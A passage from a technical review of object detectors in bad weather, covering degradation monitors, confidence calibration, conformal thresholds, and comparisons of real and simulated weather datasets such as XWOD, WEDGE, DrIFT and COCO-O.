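- **Seeing Through Fog:** they used the existing labels for dense fog and heavy snow. For rain they looked through the images and dropped doubtful ones, such as scenes with a wet road but no visible rain.
- **BDD100K:** they compared images labeled "clear" with images labeled "rainy". They again removed weak cases by hand and kept images with rain streaks, reduced visibility or water on the windshield.
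- **DSERT-RoLL:** they used the images labeled as dense fog, heavy snow and heavy rain, and tested light snow and light rain separately.

One version of the network was trained without weather effects, and another was trained with rendered weather among the damaging operations. The table gives AUROC for both.

| Collection | Weather | Without rendered weather | With rendered weather |
|---|---|---|---|
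| Seeing Through Fog | Heavy snow | 68.9 | 71.9 |
| Seeing Through Fog | Dense fog | 77.4 | 81.5 |
| Seeing Through Fog | Heavy rain | 78.8 | 86.7 |
| BDD100K | Rain | 65.0 | 88.5 |
| DSERT-RoLL | Heavy snow | 85.3 | 95.3 |
| DSERT-RoLL | Heavy rain | 64.2 | 81.3 |
| DSERT-RoLL | Dense fog | 91.0 | 97.3 |
| DSERT-RoLL | Light snow | 51.3 | 81.0 |
| DSERT-RoLL | Light rain | 60.3 | 77.6 |

Rendered weather improved every result, which is good evidence that artificial weather can help train a monitor for real weather, even if it poorly predicts how much detection will degrade. But real fog is harder to recognize than rendered fog. The AUROC was 98.7% for rendered fog at the lowest severity on COCO, compared with only 81.5% for real dense fog in Seeing Through Fog.

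Becker and colleagues don't give the share of bad-weather images that a fixed threshold would flag. Two of their baselines, which had an AUROC of 83 to 84% on COCO at severity 4, flagged only 40% and 48% of the damaged images at a 5% false alarm rate. The manifold could flag a roughly similar share in dense fog, though that depends on how the scores are distributed.

Choosing images with obvious weather makes the test cleaner but also easier than a real drive, which includes drizzle and thin mist. The clear and bad-weather images may also differ in light, place and traffic, so the network could be responding partly to those differences.

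### Degradation and detection errors

A score for how degraded an image is does not measure whthe detector is wrong on that image. A detector can find every car in a slightly blurred image and miss one in a clear image because a tree partly hides it. Becker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and describe their score as a warning signal rather than a calibrated predictor of failure.

For 24 kinds of damage at five severities each, they compared the AUROC of the degradation score with the share of its clean mAP that YOLOv10-m lost. The rank correlation across the 120 combinations was 0.85, so the kinds of damage that the monitor recognizes most easily also tend to harm detection most. The linear correlation was only 0.41. AUROC cannot exceed 100%, so two kinds of damage can both be close to that limit while one lowers the detector's mAP far more than the other.

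This result compares kinds of damage rather than single images. It shows that the monitor responds more reliably to strong noise than to a slight change of color, and that strong noise does more harm. It can't show whether, among 100 foggy images, the monitor gives the highest scores to the ones where the detector misses people. The 24 kinds of damage also belong to the family used in training and include no fog, rain or snow. The study reports no detection scores for the real weather images.

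Raising the threshold does not reliably let mildly damaged images through. In a second test, the average degradation score rose at every step in severity for only 5 of the 19 corruptions. For Gaussian noise, it mostly fell as the noise grew stronger. The training method may contribute to this, because the two images in a matching pair share the same operations but can differ in their strength. Training therefore does little to make the network separate light noise from heavy noise.

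### The cost of refusing

Suppose a camera takes 10,000 images, 9,000 in clear weather and 1,000 in fog. The detector fails on 10% of the clear images and 40% of the foggy ones, for 1,300 failures in all. A monitor flags 5% of the clear images and 90% of the foggy ones, regardless of whether the detector fails on them.

| | Flagged | Flagged, and the detector fails | Flagged, but the detector succeeds |
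|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 450 | 45 | 405 |
| Fog | 900 | 360 | 540 |
| Total | 1,350 | 405 | 945 |

The monitor rejects 1,350 images, of which the detector would have failed on 405 and handled 945. This lowers the failure rate among accepted images from 13% to 10.3%. Among accepted foggy images, the rate is still 40%, because the monitor detects fog rather than predicting detector failures. An ideal monitor would reject only the 1,300 images on which the detector fails, 50 fewer than this one rejects.

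Real detectors' performance can drop less in fog than this example assumes. In Mahin and colleagues' test on photographs taken in fog, YOLO11m found fewer people than in clear weather but the same share of cars. A monitor that rejected those images would have discarded every car YOLO11m found in them. Whether rejecting them is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss a person than to reject an image unnecessarily.

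At ten images per second, a false-alarm rate of 5% in good weather means 1,800 wrongly refused images per hour. A car can ignore a single refused image, but if the false alarms come in runs, for example whenever the sun is low, it may have to slow down or hand over control.

The monitor's reference images also need to match the conditions the detector was trained on. On MDS-A, the fog detector does about as well on foggy images as the no-effect detector does on clear ones. A degradation score that used clear images as the reference for the fog detector could reject the foggy images that detector was trained to handle. The average embedding of the detector's own training images would be a more sensible starting point, though the network would still have learned to separate images by their damage rather than by the detector's errors.

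Becker and colleagues suggest that, instead of refusing an image after a warning, a system could take another picture, clean up the image or switch to a different model. Switching could help considerably on MDS-A, where the snow detector does much better in mixed weather than the no-effect detector. A false alarm on a clear image would then reduce performance only by the difference between the two detectors on that image.

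## Confidence scores and thresholds under weather shift

Confidence scores make it possible to reject individual detections instead of a whole image. Every detection already has a score, so the simplest form of error detection is to discard those below a threshold. Engineers usually choose the threshold using images of familiar weather. For it to work equally well in fog, detections with a score of 0.6, for example, must be correct as often as they are in clear weather. Real objects must also still score above the threshold, which they may not do even when the first condition holds.

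### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of whether scores mean what they should is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the detections into bins by score, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and compares the average score in each bin with the share of its detections that are correct:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of detections in bin m, N is the total number, accₘ is the share that are correct and confₘ is the average score.

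Suppose a detector returns 100 detections. Fifty have scores around 0.9, and 40 of those are correct. The other fifty have scores around 0.4, and 10 of those are correct. The detector is overconfident in both bins, by 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 in the first and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 in the second, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

The ECE depends heavily on how many low-scoring boxes the evaluator includes. If the same detector also returns 900 boxes with a score of 0.01, and 9 of them are correct, the ECE drops to 0.015, although the boxes anyone would use haven't changed. Missed objects don't affect it, since they have no score.

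Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors on clear daytime images, tested them on real images of bad weather, and computed each detector's ECE. The table shows the results for three of the detectors.

| Detector | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.284 | 0.237 | 0.256 |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.579 |

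YOLOv8n had a slightly lower ECE at night than in clear weather, although it lost 58% of its mAP. Its scores may well be accurate for the boxes it returns, but it gives no scores to the objects it no longer finds. The large gap between YOLOv8n and the other two detectors may come partly from the number of very low-scoring boxes each returns.

*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (Huseljic, Herde and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from the University of Kassel, ranks DETR and Faster R-CNN the other way round. It tested both on COCO and on photographs of the same classes from another collection, Open Images. It used a root-mean-square version of ECE and counted each missed object as a confident prediction of "background", so misses raise the error. For ten traffic classes, the error rose from 0.036 to 0.067 for DETR and from 0.057 to 0.135 for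 Faster R-CNN. For giraffes and elephants it hardly changed, and mAP rose slightly, probably because the animals in the new photographs were larger. Calibration therefore seems to depend on how hard the new images are, not just on whether they come from a new source. The study did not vary the weather. *Assessing Distribution Shift in Probabilistic Object Detection Under Adverse Weather* (Hildebrand, Brown and colleagues, 2023) examines how weather affects detectors that also estimate how uncertain each box is.

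### Uncertainty in rendered and real weather

Diet and colleagues compared rendered and real weather in a simplified task. They cut single objects out of BDD100K street photographs, scaled each cutout to 256 by 256 pixels, and trained separate networks to name the object and to place a box around it. They used image filters to add fog and rain, each at two strengths, to the 4,867 test cutouts. For real weather, they took 2,000 cutouts of cars and pedestrians from the Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions dataset (CADC), which mostly shows snowfall.

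They also tried two ways to improve the confidence estimates. Their ensemble consists of five networks trained from different starting points. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network 20 times, switching off a random selection of neurons each time, and averages the outputs. The table gives the results for ConvNeXt-Tiny, the most robust of their three network designs. KITTI is a useful comparison because it has good weather but different cameras and streets.

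| Test cutouts | Accuracy, single network | ECE, single network | ECE, ensemble | ECE, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, unaltered | 94.8% | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| Light fog filter | 91.2% | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| Heavy fog filter | 83.0% | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.035 |
| Light rain filter | 85.0% | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| Heavy rain filter | 72.9% | 0.032 | 0.013 | 0.028 |
| CADC, real snowfall | 92.8% | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.015 |
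| KITTI, good weather | 96.5% | 0.020 | 0.008 | 0.009 |

Rendered weather harmed calibration more than real weather did. The heavy filters tripled the single network's ECE, while real snowfall left it unchanged. Sun and colleagues found something similar with segmentation models, whose calibration worsened in SHIFT's simulated fog and rain but not in real fog and rain. However, even the highest ECE in the table is small, at 0.035, which means that confidence and accuracy differ by 3.5 percentage points on average.

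In both kinds of weather, an ensemble was more accurate than the single network in every test and never had a higher ECE. Dropout lowered the ECE under both rain filters but raised it by half in real snowfall.

The ensemble's calibration for box position was better under the filters than on the unaltered cutouts, but worse in real snowfall. Its error, measured with a version of ECE for box coordinates, was 0.299 on the unaltered cutouts, between 0.269 and 0.286 under the filters, and 0.331 in real snowfall. But the error was 0.344 on KITTI, where the weather was good, so the change of camera and place could explain the whole rise from 0.299 to 0.331.

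This experiment can't show whether the filters are realistic, because it has no rendered snow to compare with the real snowfall and almost no real fog to compare with the fog filter. The networks had also seen snow in training, where about 8% of the cutouts came from snowy scenes and only 0.1% from foggy ones. Every cutout contains one clearly visible object, so the networks could neither miss an object nor return a ghost detection. The results therefore apply to the score of a box that a detector has already placed more or less correctly.

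### When a threshold fails but the ranking holds

AUROC for single detections measures whether correct detections tend to rank above wrong ones. AUROC can stay high in new weather while a fixed threshold stops working. Patel and Jung (2026) found this in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, using detectors that locate cars in laser scans. They ran an ensemble of four detectors on the nuScenes driving data and rejected detections with low average confidence. They set the threshold in clear weather so that, on average, at most 10% of the accepted detections in a frame would be wrong, then used the same threshold in rain.

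AUROC went from 0.844 in clear weather to 0.856 in rain, so the ranking was no worse. But the average share of wrong detections among the accepted ones rose from 9% to 17%. One reason is that 42% of all detections were wrong in rain, compared with 33% in clear weather. A threshold that accepted 80% of correct detections and 20% of wrong ones in both conditions would separate the two groups equally well, but 11% of the detections it accepted would be wrong in clear weather and 15% in rain.

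Patel and Jung caution that the rise looks clear only if every frame counts as an independent observation, and frames from the same 20-second scene show mostly the same cars. Showing that a limit α holds takes at least about 3/α independent scenes, or roughly 30 for a limit of 10%, even if none of them has an error. Each part of their rain data had only 9 to 12 scenes. When they counted scenes instead of frames, they could not tell whether the threshold exceeded its limit in rain.

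### A separate threshold for each kind of weather

An engineer who wants to limit missed objects rather than wrong detections has to lower the confidence threshold, and Taylor and colleagues tested how far to lower it in each kind of weather. They used a COCO-pretrained YOLOv8x model without changing it. Their bad-weather photographs came from BDD100K and from DAWN, a collection of real traffic scenes in fog, rain, snow and sand.

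Their method is conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024. It takes n labeled calibration images from one kind of weather. The loss of an image is the share of its true objects that have no matching detection above the threshold, and R is the average loss over the n images. The engineer picks the highest threshold for which

(n·R + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the largest acceptable share of missed objects. With 200 calibration images and α = 0.2, R can be at most (0.2 × 201 − 1)/200 = 0.196. With only 20 images the limit is 0.16, and with fewer than four no threshold can pass.

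The rule assumes that the next image has a loss of 1, the highest possible value, because the engineer doesn't know its actual loss. If the engineer did know it, they could choose the highest threshold at which the average loss of the n calibration images and the new image is at most α. If the images are exchangeable, meaning that any of them could equally well have been the new one, the new image's expected loss at that threshold would also be at most α. Assuming a loss of 1 can only lower the threshold, which never increases the number of missed objects.

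*Conformal risk control* can bound other losses too. Taylor and colleagues took the idea of calibrating a detector's threshold from *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025). One loss in that paper is 0 whenever the detector keeps at least as many boxes as there are true objects, so a ghost detection can offset a missed pedestrian. Taylor and colleagues' loss is stricter because it requires a matching box for each object.

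With the limit on the share of missed objects set at 20% (α = 0.2), a single threshold for all of DAWN missed 25.1% of objects in fog, averaged over images. The missed share in fog exceeded the limit in 98% of 200 random splits into calibration and test images. Using a separate threshold for each kind of weather lowered the missed share to 18.8–19.4% in all of them, with 1.6 to 6.2 false boxes per image.

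Keeping misses within the 20% limit produced many more false boxes at night. On BDD100K, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28 to 36% of objects at night. Separate night thresholds brought the miss rate back within the limit, but with 43 to 117 false boxes per image. If an image contains 15 objects and the detector finds 12, precision is 0.22 with 43 false boxes and 0.09 with 117, so a planner that braked for every box would brake too often to drive normally.

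Limiting missed objects lets in many false boxes, partly because no threshold can recover an object that has no box. Between 11 and 18% of objects had no matching box even at a score of 0.001, the lowest that Taylor and colleagues kept, so a 10% limit on misses was impossible to meet. If the detector never boxes 18% of the objects at night, a 20% limit allows the threshold to reject only another 2%. The threshold must then be low enough to accept almost every correct box, along with the many false boxes at the same scores.

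### What the guarantee covers

The expected share of missed objects in a new image is guaranteed to be at most α, provided the image is exchangeable with the calibration images. This expectation is an average over possible calibration sets and new images, so the share missed in a particular image can exceed α, and an unlucky calibration set can produce a threshold for which the average share missed exceeds α.

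Every image also has the same weight, however many objects it contains. Suppose the detector finds the only car in each of nine images but misses all 20 pedestrians in a tenth. The average loss is 0.1, within a limit of 0.2, although the detector missed 20 of the 29 objects. An engineer concerned about pedestrians would have to calibrate a separate threshold for them, which requires enough calibration images with pedestrians in every kind of weather.

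The system also has to select the right threshold for the weather. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate the weather from the camera image, but their estimators couldn't reliably identify fog, the condition in which the shared threshold had failed. A system that can't identify the weather could always use the lowest of the calibrated thresholds. The limit would still hold in each calibrated condition, since lowering the threshold never adds misses, but the car would have to deal with the extra false boxes on clear days too.

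If the system switches thresholds correctly when a drive passes from fog into rain, the expected loss is at most α in each part and therefore over the whole drive, however long each part lasts. But an image with both fog and rain belongs to neither calibration set. For such images, the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on how much they differ from the calibration images, and an operator normally doesn't know this difference.

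MDS-A would be a good dataset for measuring how badly such thresholds fail. It has 100 held-out images for calibration in each of six kinds of weather, and its mixed test sets combine effects that the calibration images show mostly one at a time. With α = 0.2, R would have to be at most 0.192 on each held-out set. The test would also show how many objects missed on test set 2 have a low-scoring box that a lower threshold could recover.

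### Setting the price of a miss

Taylor and colleagues consider the unpredictable number of false boxes a serious flaw, and they propose choosing the exchange rate instead. The engineer sets λ, the number of false boxes worth accepting to avoid one missed object. If a box has a probability p of being a real object, keeping it costs 1 − p false boxes on average, and discarding it costs λp. Keeping it is the better choice when

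p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

With λ = 10, the system keeps every box that has at least a 9.1% chance of being real. This cut-off doesn't depend on the weather, provided p is correct in all weather. In fog the system would still miss more objects, but each box it reported would be worth keeping. Consistent with this, Taylor and colleagues found that when they measured total cost this way, separate thresholds for each kind of weather brought almost no benefit, with costs between 0.98 and 1.03 times that of a single threshold.

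A second model estimated p from the detector's scores and other outputs for each box. It was trained on about 22,000 labeled BDD100K images, and its ECE on other BDD100K images was only about 0.001. In DAWN's fog, however, 17% of the boxes with an estimated p near the 9.1% cut-off were real objects. Because the model underestimated p there, at λ = 10 the system would discard some boxes worth keeping.

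## Tests on real bad weather

A simulated weather test is most useful if it predicts how much accuracy a detector will lose in real weather, or at least which detector will lose the least. Checking this requires labeled photographs of real bad weather, and most collections are small. Foggy Driving, which Taylor and colleagues mention, has only 101 images, and DAWN, which they used, has 1,000.

### XWOD

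*XWOD* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much larger collection of 10,010 photographs with 42,924 boxes. The images come from public archives of traffic and weather photography, web platforms such as YouTube, and dashboard cameras. The boxes mark cars, people, trucks, motorcycles, bicycles and buses, and each image has one of seven weather labels.

XWOD's annotators boxed an object only if they could confidently recognize it, and left out heavily obscured silhouettes. As a result, missing a pedestrian who is only a faint shape in the fog doesn't lower a detector's score, and finding that pedestrian counts as a false positive. MDS-A probably has the opposite problem, because its simulator may box cars that the fog hides completely.

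Chen and colleagues trained three YOLO families in five sizes on 6,206 of the images and tested them on 2,060 others. The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5, except in the last column.

| Family | Smallest | Medium | Large | Largest | Best COCO-style mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 49.2 | 54.7 | 52.5 | 52.7 | 32.2 |
| YOLOv11 | 46.9 | 53.8 | 52.1 | 52.6 | 31.9 |
| YOLOv26 | 46.3 | 53.3 | 54.0 | 53.6 | 32.8 |

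They conclude that neither newer nor larger models are consistently better. That holds at an IoU of 0.5, where the medium YOLOv8 scores highest. But on the stricter COCO-style measure, the three largest YOLOv26 models score highest. These leads are a point or two at most, which could be chance if each model was trained only once.

The differences between kinds of weather are much larger. These are the results for the medium YOLOv11:

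| Weather | Images in XWOD | Share of boxes that are people | mAP | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 1,164 | 27% | 69.0 | 58% |
| Rain | 665 | 9% | 60.5 | 62% |
| Flooding | 5,151 | 32% | 42.9 | 44% |
| Snow | 1,203 | 6% | 38.5 | 32% |
| Haze, sand or dust | 560 | 14% | 29.9 | 35% |
| Fog | 306 | 15% | 23.5 | 22% |
| Wildfire | 961 | 37% | 17.9 | 15% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the low scores in fog and wildfire smoke to lost contrast. This is plausible, but the fog score also depends on a few objects. Their percentages imply that XWOD's foggy images contain about 4 bicycles and 9 motorcycles, so the test set probably has about one bicycle and two motorcycles. Each class counts for a sixth of the mAP. If the detector missed all three objects, its mAP would be 35 over the other four classes, compared with 23.5 over all six.

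The seven scores may also come from seven different models. Their average, weighted by the number of images, is about 43, but the same detector scores 53.8 on the whole test set. The results also list a final training loss for each kind of weather, which would make sense if Chen and colleagues had trained a separate model on each. If so, the fog model had only about 190 training images, which would partly explain its low score.

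### What training on XWOD does elsewhere

Chen and colleagues also tested their XWOD-trained detectors on three other collections, RTTS, DAWN and WEDGE, without further training. RTTS has 4,322 photographs of haze in China. WEDGE has 3,360 synthetic images, which Marathe, Ramanan and colleagues (2023, *WEDGE*) made with the image generator DALL-E 2. The table compares the medium YOLOv8 with the published results that Chen and colleagues chose as baselines.

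| Test images | Trained on XWOD | Baseline | Baseline detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTTS | 63.00 | 40.37 | An unnamed "standard" detector |
| DAWN | 59.94 | 32.75 | An ensemble from an earlier study |
| WEDGE | 61.12 | 45.41 | Faster R-CNN, trained on COCO and then on WEDGE |

The relative gains are 56%, 83% and 35%, but Chen and colleagues caution that this isn't a controlled comparison, because the detectors, training data and test procedures all differ. They don't say what data the RTTS baseline was trained on. An earlier team tested the DAWN ensemble on 500 random DAWN images, and neither Chen and colleagues nor Marathe and colleagues say what data it was trained on.

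Marathe and colleagues had already reported a better baseline for DAWN. Their Faster R-CNN, trained only on COCO's everyday photographs, got an mAP of 48.55 on all of DAWN. Training on XWOD improves on that result by 11 points instead of 27.

The WEDGE baseline is an average over five classes, and it is low partly because one of them is vans, for which the detector had an average precision of only 10.5. XWOD has no van class. Averaged over the other four classes, the baseline is 54.1, which reduces the gain from 16 points to 7.

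YOLOv8 is also a newer design than Faster R-CNN, so the remaining gains may not all come from the weather images. To isolate the effect of XWOD, someone would have to train the same YOLOv8 on a similar number of clear-weather traffic images and test it on the same three collections.

The same detector can also score very differently on two collections of similar real weather. The medium YOLOv11 has an mAP of 54.6 on RTTS's hazy photographs, but only 29.9 on XWOD's haze, sand and dust images and 23.5 on its fog images. A simulated fog test that correctly predicted one of these scores would be far off for another.

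### Real and generated weather

WEDGE allows a comparison between generated and real weather. Marathe and colleagues prompted DALL-E 2 with phrases that combined an object, a type of road and one of 16 weather or seasonal conditions, then drew the bounding boxes by hand. Dusty scenes occasionally include alien creatures, probably because the generator associates dust with Mars, and some images show a tornado directly on top of a car.

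The next table gives the results of the COCO-trained Faster R-CNN on DAWN and WEDGE, as average precision over cars, people, buses and trucks.

| Weather | Real (DAWN) | Generated (WEDGE) |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 59.2 | 18.8 |
| Rain | 51.8 | 35.8 |
| Fog | 51.2 | 36.1 |
| Dust | 49.9 | 19.9 |

Snow was the easiest of the four weather types in real photographs but the hardest in WEDGE's generated images. Some of these scores are unreliable because they are based on few objects, and the generated dust images contain no labeled people. Even so, anyone who used WEDGE to decide which weather needed the most attention would have wrongly chosen snow.

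Tests on generated weather also ranked the detectors in the wrong order. Marathe and colleagues tested three versions of Faster R-CNN, two with a MobileNet feature extractor and one with ResNet-50. Over the same four classes, the three scored 26.6, 43.3 and 52.2 on the real photographs in DAWN, and 31.4, 34.0 and 28.5 on the generated images in WEDGE. The version that scored highest on DAWN scored lowest on WEDGE. With only three detectors this could be a coincidence, and weather from an image generator may be unrealistic in different ways than weather from a game engine.

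Training on WEDGE had mixed effects in real weather. It raised the best detector's average precision for trucks on DAWN from 30.5 to 35.0, but lowered it for people from 70.3 to 54.3. Marathe and colleagues point out that DALL-E 2 drew trucks well and people badly. *Vision in adverse weather* (2022), a study of detectors for racing cars, had similarly uneven results with generated night scenes and water drops on the lens. Training on generated night scenes improved detection in real night scenes and through real water drops. Training on generated drops helped three detectors with real drops and slightly harmed two others.

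### DrIFT

A simulator's weather may matter less than the fact that the whole scene is simulated. *DrIFT* (Dadboud, Azad and colleagues, 2024) measured both effects with one detector. Its dataset has 47,991 images of drones in flight, some real and some from AirSim, the simulator also used for MDS-A. The images vary in viewpoint, season, weather and background, but all the bad weather is simulated because the team could not fly real drones in it.

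They trained Faster R-CNN on simulated images of drones seen from the ground against a winter sky in normal weather. They then changed one or more of these properties in the test images. The table gives average precision (AP) at an IoU of 0.5 for drones against the sky, and the team's uncertainty measure, where higher values mean less certainty.

| Test images | AP | Change in AP | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
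| Same conditions as in training | 67.1 | | 0.36 |
| Simulated rain | 75.8 | +13% | 0.39 |
| Simulated snow | 63.0 | −6% | 0.47 |
| Simulated fog | 98.7 | +47% | 0.45 |
| Seen from the air, in winter | 35.6 | −47% | 0.43 |
| Seen from the air, in simulated snow | 19.8 | −70% | 0.48 |
| Real photographs, normal weather | 9.5 | −86% | 0.54 |

Going from simulated to real images lowered AP by 58 points, while the worst simulated weather lowered it by 4 in images taken from the ground. Drones appear slightly larger in the real ground images than in the simulated ones, at least in the training sets, so size is unlikely to explain the drop. But the camera and location changed along with the realism of the images, and any of these could be responsible.

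The background also mattered more than the weather. AP was 54.7 for drones seen against the ground and 0.2 for drones seen against trees. Season had a large effect too. For drones seen from the air, AP was 35.6 in winter, 74.3 in summer and 81.0 in fall.

Drones were easier to detect in simulated fog, perhaps because fog turns the sky into a plain grey background that makes them stand out. Or the drones in the foggy images may have been easier to detect anyway, since the foggy and clear images show different scenes. All of DrIFT's bad-weather images have the sky as background, so they can't show how fog affects the detection of drones in front of trees. In images taken from the air, drones were as easy to detect in fog as in normal weather, but AP fell by 27% in rain and 44% in snow.

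These results mean that a detector can handle a simulator's weather well and still fail on real images in good weather. MDS-A's detectors wouldn't necessarily lose 86% of their performance on real aerial photographs, since detecting cars and buildings from above is a different task. The team's method for adapting a detector with unlabeled target images closed little of the gap. It raised AP over all backgrounds in the real photographs from 3.2 to between 5.7 and 8.9, while a detector trained on real photographs with sky backgrounds reached 34.4.

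### DrIFT's uncertainty measure

The uncertainty measure, MCDO-map, combines the repeated runs of Monte Carlo dropout into one map of the image. It works as follows.

1. In each run, every pixel inside a detected box gets the box's score for "drone" and one minus that score for "background". Pixels outside all boxes count as background.
2. The software averages the maps over all runs.
3. For each pixel, it computes the entropy of the averaged scores, which is highest when "drone" and "background" are equally likely. It also computes how much the scores vary from run to run.

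A box that appears in only half of the runs makes its pixels highly uncertain. Unlike earlier methods, this one doesn't have to match boxes from different runs to the same object. But if no run detects a drone, its pixels get the lowest uncertainty, just as empty sky does, so the measure can't reveal the miss.

MCDO-map is a good indicator that images have changed. For each test set, Dadboud and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how much the distribution of the detector's features differed from that under the training conditions. MCDO-map's correlation with this divergence was 0.81, the highest of the uncertainty measures they tried.

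Uncertainty is much worse at showing whether the detector is failing. In simulated fog, it rose although AP was close to perfect. Calculated from the published values, the correlation between uncertainty and AP for objects against the sky is about −0.35 over 11 sets of test images, and only −0.07 without the real photographs. The uncertainty covers whole images, including those with other backgrounds, which may hide part of the relation. But an operator who stopped trusting the detector whenever uncertainty rose would have rejected the fog images, on which the detector did best. Becker and colleagues' degradation score has the same weakness.

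### COCO-O and effective robustness

Detectors that do well on ordinary images usually do better on unusual ones too, so a high score in bad weather doesn't show that a detector is especially robust. *COCO-O* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) corrects for this with a measure called effective robustness.

COCO-O has 6,782 images from web searches, with the 80 object classes of COCO. They fall into six groups: weather, paintings, handmade objects, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. Mao and colleagues plotted the COCO-O mAP of 11 older detectors against their COCO mAP and fitted a line with a slope of 0.45. Effective robustness is the distance of a detector from that line:

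effective robustness = COCO-O mAP − 0.45 × COCO mAP

Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 feature extractor has a COCO mAP of 37.4, so the line predicts 0.45 × 37.4 = 16.8 on COCO-O. It actually scores 16.4, which is about as well as expected from its COCO score and gives it an effective robustness of −0.4.

Mao and colleagues report that this detector loses 55.7% of its mAP on COCO-O, but most of that loss comes from the artworks. On the 961 weather images, its mAP is 25.1, a loss of 33%. Weather is the easiest of the six groups because it usually leaves an object's shape, texture and color recognizable.

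| Detector | COCO mAP | COCO-O mAP | Effective robustness | mAP on weather images | Share of COCO mAP kept in weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 37.4 | 16.4 | −0.4 | 25.1 | 67% |
| Faster R-CNN, PVTv2-B2 | 45.6 | 24.9 | +4.3 | 37.8 | 83% |
| DETR | 42.0 | 17.1 | −1.8 | 30.0 | 71% |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 18.5 | −1.5 | 30.2 | 68% |

Mao and colleagues tested more than 100 detectors and found that most older ones stayed close to the line, so years of improvement on COCO had brought little extra robustness. The feature extractor mattered most, as it did in Michaelis and colleagues' corruption tests. Replacing ResNet-50 with PVTv2-B2, a transformer, raised Faster R-CNN's effective robustness by almost 5 points.

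They also conclude that DETR and its relatives are less robust than older designs, but this doesn't hold for weather. DETR kept a slightly larger share of its mAP on the weather images than Faster R-CNN with the same feature extractor. Its negative effective robustness comes mostly from groups such as sketches and cartoons, where it scored lower than Faster R-CNN despite its higher COCO mAP. The weather result is the relevant one for MDS-A, whose baseline detectors are all DETR models.

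Detectors built on very large pre-trained models had the highest effective robustness. EVA scored 64.2 on COCO and 57.8 on COCO-O, giving it an effective robustness of 28.9 points. Among detectors trained without extra data, the highest value was 7.9. Mao and colleagues warn that the large models' training data may have included pictures like those in COCO-O, which would make the benchmark a weaker test of how they handle unfamiliar images. A car company, however, would probably not object to a detector that had already been trained on plenty of fog. The ranking dates from 2023, so it leaves out newer detectors such as YOLOv11 and RF-DETR.

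Mao and colleagues compared COCO-O with the corrupted version of COCO from Michaelis and colleagues. As detectors' ordinary COCO scores rose, their scores on the corrupted images rose more steadily than their scores on COCO-O. The corrupted images therefore seem to add less information beyond the ordinary score than COCO-O does. The comparison gives another reason to doubt Fréchet Inception Distance as a predictor of failure. The distance from COCO is 132 for COCO-O and only 41 for the corrupted images, but Faster R-CNN's losses on the two sets are similar, at 55.7% and 49.8%.

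### Whether rendered weather predicts real weather

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested the question directly in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, though for semantic segmentation rather than detection. They took many models trained on Cityscapes and scored each one on Cityscapes photographs with the same 15 corruptions as Michaelis and colleagues' benchmark, at severity 3, and again on ACDC's real photographs. They then computed the correlation between the two scores across the models.

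| Artificial effect | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models, though they note that some individual effects are not. The correlation for snow supports their conclusion. For fog, scores on the artificial version explain only about 12% of the variation in scores on the real thing (the square of the correlation). Artificial frost, a semi-transparent picture of ice laid over the photograph, predicts scores in real fog better than artificial fog does. So an effect's resemblance to real weather is not a reliable guide to how well it ranks models.

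Even the high correlations may be weak evidence that artificial snow resembles real snow, because a model that is better in general will tend to score higher on both tests. Subtracting the score predicted from each model's clear-weather result, as effective robustness does, would remove much of this effect. A correlation also does not measure how much scores drop. It could be perfect even if every model lost twice as much in real snow as in artificial snow.

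Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for many object detectors in matching kinds of weather. The closest evidence is mixed. Sun and colleagues' comparison of SHIFT with BDD100K suggests that simulated results apply to real conditions, but Arsenos and colleagues' aircraft tests suggest that they may not.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) made a dataset, *S2R-Bench*, for comparing real and simulated bad weather. They drove one car about 700 km around Beijing in snow, fog and normal weather, then used four simulation programs to add bad weather to some of the normal recordings, so the real and simulated sets share the same camera and city. The simulated images still look noticeably different from the real ones, and Wang and colleagues point out that existing simulations leave out effects such as snow-covered cars and ice on the sensors.

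Other researchers do an easier check, which is whether artificial weather looks real. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, matches its artificial rain and snow to photographs of real rain and snow, using two appearance statistics for each. It notes that this doesn't test whether models would rank the same way in real weather. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that simulated rain for vehicle tests should meet a stricter standard: perception results should follow the same patterns as in real rain.

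HazyDet would be a good dataset for testing whether simulated fog can stand in for real fog in drone images. *AegisBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding people in search-and-rescue images, describes HazyDet as a combination of artificial haze and real foggy drone photographs. If a dozen detectors ranked the same way on both parts after correcting for their clear-weather scores, that would be much better evidence for using simulated fog than any resemblance between the images.

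### Weaknesses of real photographs

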